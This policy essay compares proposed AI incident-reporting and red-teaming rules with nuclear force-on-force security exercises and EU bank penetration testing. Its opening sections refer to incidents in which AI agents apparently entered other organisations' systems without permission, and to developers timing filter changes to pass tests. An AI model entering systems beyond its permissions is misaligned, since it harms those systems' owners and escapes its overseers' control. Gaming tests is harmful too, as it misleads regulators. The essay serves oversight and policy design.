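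OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and faster automatic searches could have shortened that. It then took another 29 days to email a warning, which took nine more to reach the prime minister's office. More computing power would not have shortened the later delays, because they came from people deciding whom to tell and how urgently.

The state laws give developers a reason not to look for incidents, because the time limit for reporting starts only when a developer learns of one. A law could correct this by requiring developers to search their agents' records on a fixed schedule. Services Australia heard about the breach after twelve weeks. With monthly searches and a 72-hour deadline, it would have heard within about five, provided the search found the breach.

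Developers should have to report certain actions by a model, regardless of how much harm they caused. Entering someone else's system without permission is a good candidate, because the developer can recognise it without estimating damage. The developer would have to tell the system's owner as well as the regulator. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that California's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair objection, because officials could receive more trivial reports than they can handle. A one-page form would be enough for most incidents, with a full investigation of the worst cases and a random sample of the rest. California still has to decide how to sort incidents, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

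Someone independent also has to read the records, and Ekati is a possible model for funding this. A levy on large developers could finance a permanent body with access to their incident logs. Hospitals, software hosts and others whose systems agents might enter could choose some of its members, and developers would have to answer its recommendations in public. Without such a body, OpenAI was able to limit the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine only 18 days of activity from late June, although it had noticed irregularities in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the attack or fixed its causes, so their review did not cover the management part of follow-up.

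## What happened when other industries were required to test adversarially

An environmental assessor forecasts what a project will do, whereas a red team attacks something that already exists, so the environmental record could be a poor guide to AI testing. Two other industries are a closer comparison. American nuclear plants have faced mock armed attacks since 1991, and the European Union now requires many large banks to let hired hackers attack their live computer systems. Like environmental assessment, both regimes have had trouble over who controls the test, but they have done better at getting someone to fix the problems it finds.

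### A mock attack on a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, tests their security with force-on-force exercises. A team playing terrorists tries to reach enough safety equipment that it could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Everyone uses simulated weapons, and a second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

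The attackers must stay within the "design basis threat", a largely secret description of the size, training and weapons of the force that a plant must be able to defeat. According to background material that the NRC published in 2026, inspectors spend a week touring the site, rehearsing attacks on a model of it and writing scenarios aimed at its weak points. They return about two weeks later to watch the exercise and judge whether the defence was effective.

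Nuclear plants at first took part in these tests voluntarily, about once every eight years. In 2005 Congress added Section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, as quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires the NRC to evaluate each plant at least once every three years, to simulate the defined threat "to the maximum extent practicable" and to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the result.

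### A year's notice and rubber guns

By 1998, mock attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined 80 reports on exercises held up to September 2001 and found that the results depended heavily on how the plant had prepared.

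| Defences on the day | Plants | Lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| As in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| Strengthened for the test | 45 | 10 (22%) |

The NRC gave owners up to 12 months' notice so that they could arrange the second shift of guards. Many used the time to add guards and barriers or to train for the exercise. Only 11 of the 80 reports mentioned extra guards, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises had used them, with forces averaging 80 percent more guards than the number in the plan. Some plants in the table's first row probably had extra guards too, so the failure rate might have been higher than 54 percent with ordinary defences. Owners could send the extra guards home after the inspectors left, because the NRC could enforce only what was in the plan.

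The Energy Department, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, also gave long notice and allowed sites to strengthen their defences. But it required the sites to write every improvement into their security plans, and inspectors returned to check. AI testing needs the same rule. A developer could tighten a model's filters the day before the testers arrive and loosen them a week later, when customers complain about refusals. Even short notice is enough to distort an AI test, because a developer can change a filter in minutes, while a nuclear site needs months to add a guard post.

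The attackers were also weak. Owners recruited off-duty guards and even managers, few of whom had been trained to attack a site, and gave them rubber guns. In one exercise the judges couldn't tell when anyone had fired or whom they had hit. The official in charge told GAO that the NRC had left out some capabilities in the defined threat because using them all would have produced too many defeats and might have ended the programme.

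That fear was reasonable. Lyman recounts that the industry, embarrassed by its losses, pressed the NRC to close the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. The NRC restored it only after dissenting staff took their objections to the press. A regulator that depends on an industry's goodwill has a reason to keep its tests easy, even if the industry doesn't pay it.

### One company on both sides

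The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and relaunched them in November 2004. The new exercises assumed a stronger threat, used trained attackers and recorded hits with laser equipment. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC also cut the notice plants received to between 8 and 12 weeks. But it let the industry provide the attackers. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants.

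Wackenhut's attackers were now testing the company's own guards, and could go easy on them to avoid embarrassing them. After protests from Congress and campaigners, the company and the institute promised that the attack team's manager would report directly to the chief executive rather than to the head of the guard business, that the team would include guards from rival firms, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

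The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) called these steps reasonable but found that they were voluntary, that the NRC had no power to enforce them, and that they could not guarantee separation. In March 2006 the manager of the attack team moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating.

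Cheating compromised a June 2003 test of the guards at another nuclear site, the Energy Department's Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. The test was supposed to supply realistic data for the site's security plan, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), but two Wackenhut supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks the day before. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the department's inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable", and that investigators found evidence of cheating at Y-12 going back two decades.

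Hiring someone else would have been difficult. The Energy Department had offered to supply the NRC with attackers, but it would probably have hired them from a Wackenhut subsidiary, though one that guarded no commercial nuclear plants. The pool of AI evaluation specialists is similarly small.

The NRC's best protection was that it did not have to rely on the attackers' own account of the tests. Its inspectors chose the targets and approved the attack plans, its contractors followed the attackers around the site, and it judged the outcome itself. Gujarat's factory auditors, by contrast, took their measurements with nobody watching. A conflict of interest does less damage when the regulator can see the work, which suggests that AI regulators should attend some tests even if they can't afford to run them.

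### What the exercises found and fixed

GAO staff watched one plant do badly in three exercises. Attackers got into the protected area every time and reached their targets twice, although it was unclear whether the guards should have been credited with stopping them first. The NRC made the owner install more equipment, kept its inspectors on site until it was installed, and scheduled another test. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the guards then defended the plant successfully.

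Reading the plant's documents would probably not have had the same effect. Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress that the NRC's review of new security plans was done mostly on paper, and that owners had largely written the plans from a template. More than twenty years later, the NRC still reported that exercises revealed weaknesses that were hard to see in plans. Illinois's AI auditors will face the same problem if they only read records.

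Plants now fail these exercises much less often. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, including two at a fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective. The trade magazine POWER reported one failure in 23 exercises in 2014.

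These figures exaggerate the improvement a little. The early studies counted plants that lost at least one exercise, while the recent reports count exercises. If the two failures in 2025 happened at different sites, 2 of the 18 sites inspected failed, or 11 percent. That is still far below half, even though the attackers had become better trained and equipped. Security almost certainly improved, but the exercises were not the only cause. Owners spent over $1.2 billion on security in the years after September 2001, much of it to meet new NRC orders.

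A high pass rate also depends on what the attackers are allowed to do. GAO found that when the NRC revised the defined threat in 2003, its analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly over cost. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts considered plausible, without any explicit standard for what a private guard force should have to face. The NRC said the analysts made their changes after further study of the intelligence and of what was reasonable to require, but GAO thought the industry at least appeared to have influenced the process. AI developers have a similar opportunity for influence under Europe's Code of Practice, which defines best practice by what providers accept.

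### The NRC gives up control

In April 2026 the commissioners decided to hand most of the programme to plant owners. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) lets owners help write the scenarios now. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, it replaces the NRC's own exercises with a single exercise that the owner runs and the NRC observes. The commissioners went further than the staff had asked, since the staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

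The commissioners also accepted a staff proposal to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". The staff argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset, in which owners disputed scenarios instead of fixing weaknesses, and that an exercise's artificial conditions could distort its result. Failure had carried little penalty anyway, because the NRC had rated every ineffective exercise since 2018 "green", the mildest of its four grades. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress will lose its simplest measure of whether plants can defend themselves.

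*Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the NRC's wider overhaul of security inspections on the grounds that 25 years of experience allow the agency to keep the same goals with about half the resources. This is a serious argument because plants have improved. Lyman replies that the industry had wanted to test itself since the 1990s, and calls the decision "legally dubious" because the 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations. The critics' best evidence is in the staff's own background paper, which lists three protections against conflicts of interest (independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by the NRC) and adds that owners' own exercises use none of them.

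The industry tried to take over the tests in the 1990s, when plants were failing nearly half of them and the results were embarrassing. It succeeded in 2026, when plants were passing nearly all of them and the tests looked unnecessary. Lawmakers who require AI red teaming should expect both complaints, and should specify in the law who controls the tests as well as how often they happen.

### Hired hackers in the banks

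Central banks applied the same idea to computer systems. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 for the firms most important to Britain's financial system. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common method that national authorities could adopt. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests at financial firms chosen by the authorities, normally at least once every three years. Because the authorities choose the firms, a bank can't exempt itself the way employers could under New York City's hiring law.

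The three schemes share a basic sequence, known as threat-led penetration testing:

1. **Threat intelligence.** Specialists study which criminals or foreign states might realistically attack this bank and what they would want. They turn their findings into scenarios.
2. **Live attack.** Testers carry out the scenarios against the systems that the bank uses for its real business. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it, but the security staff don't know. The EU's detailed rules require at least 12 weeks for this stage.
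3. **Joint review.** The testers and the security staff go through the attack together to find out what the defenders missed and why.
4. **Remediation plan.** The bank sets out how it will repair the weaknesses and sends the plan to its supervisor.

The bank chooses and pays the testers, as a mining company pays its consultants, but within limits. British firms choose from accredited providers. Under the EU act, the authority must approve the scope, and a firm may use its own staff as testers only with the authority's permission. A firm that does so must buy its threat intelligence from outside and use outside testers for every third test. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outside testers. Europe's Code of Practice for AI is looser because it exempts some developers from using outside evaluators.

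British regulators publish summaries of what the tests find, without naming firms. The same weaknesses keep appearing: poorly controlled passwords and access rights, outdated or badly configured software, slow detection of intruders, and staff whom a stranger can deceive. This doesn't show that testing fails to get weaknesses fixed, because different firms take the test each year and a skilled team given several months will nearly always find something. Only the results of repeat tests at the same bank could show whether testing leads to fixes, and regulators keep those private.

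Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU gives a pass or fail. That probably makes banks more willing to accept a hard test, since a bank that does badly has to fix the weaknesses but doesn't get a failing grade. This approach works only if a supervisor reads the repair plan and follows up on it. Bank supervisors can do that because they monitor large banks continuously. Europe's AI Office would find it much harder because it has few staff.

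### Against the three tests of ritual compliance

In both regimes a regulator can check the defenders' claims, because an attack either reaches its target or doesn't, and people other than the defenders see the result. The public can check only totals or general themes. Environmental assessment under NEPA has nearly the opposite problem, because outsiders can read hundreds of pages of forecasts but hardly anyone compares them with the outcome.

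A mock attack comes too late to change the largest decision, whether to build the reactor near a city, while an environmental study is at least done before construction. But a mock attack can force repairs, such as the $37 million worth described above, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if its security is bad enough.

Mandatory adversarial testing does best at follow-up. Environmental agencies usually lose interest in a project after approving it, but managers at a tested plant or bank know that another test is due within about three years. That gives them a reason to keep the repairs in place, provided the next test is as demanding as the last.

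### What AI laws could borrow

| Feature | Nuclear plants, to 2025 | Banks under the EU act | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator sets or approves the scenario | Yes | Yes | Europe and China list risks; developers design the tests |
| Visible pass or fail | Yes | No | Only in China |
| Test on the live system | Yes, with simulated weapons | Yes | Partly; Europe tests the model with customers' tools |
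| Required repair | Yes | Yes, through a plan | The European Commission can order it; American state laws don't require it |
| Repeat test | Every three years | Normally every three years | Mostly when a new model appears |

The live test would add the most. AI red teams mainly attack a model, but many safeguards are outside it, in the software and people that watch for misuse. Suppose a regulator approved a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, and outside testers pursued it for a month through ordinary customer accounts. Only three managers at the company would know. The test would measure whether anyone noticed, how long they took and whom they told. A drill like this could have shown OpenAI how slowly it would notice something like the Medicare breach.

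A law could also require the same testers to test again after the developer makes repairs, using both their original approach and some new ones. Without new approaches, the developer might repair only the exact weakness it had been shown.

### What mock attacks leave unproved

Secrecy protects plants and banks from real attackers but also makes weak regulators harder to criticize. GAO noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to reassure people about plant security. Readers of the public reports can't tell which plant failed, how hard the exercise was, or whether the owner made lasting repairs.

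Both regimes also prepare for attackers that somebody has already imagined. The defined threat for nuclear plants excludes attack from the air, even though hijacked aircraft prompted its revision in 2003. Bank testers start from intelligence about known groups. This approach suits AI risks such as a criminal seeking help with a weapon. But testers working from past attackers would be unlikely to have anticipated the Medicare breach, so AI testers also need some time to work without a set scenario.

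There is little evidence that mock attacks prevent real ones. No terrorist group is known to have stormed an American nuclear plant, either before the exercises began or since, so nobody can say whether the exercises deterred an attack. Banks would be better to study because they suffer attacks constantly. European countries adopted these tests for banks in different years, so supervisors could compare serious breaches at tested and untested banks of similar size. They would have to allow for authorities choosing the most important banks for testing, and for banks with better detection reporting more breaches.
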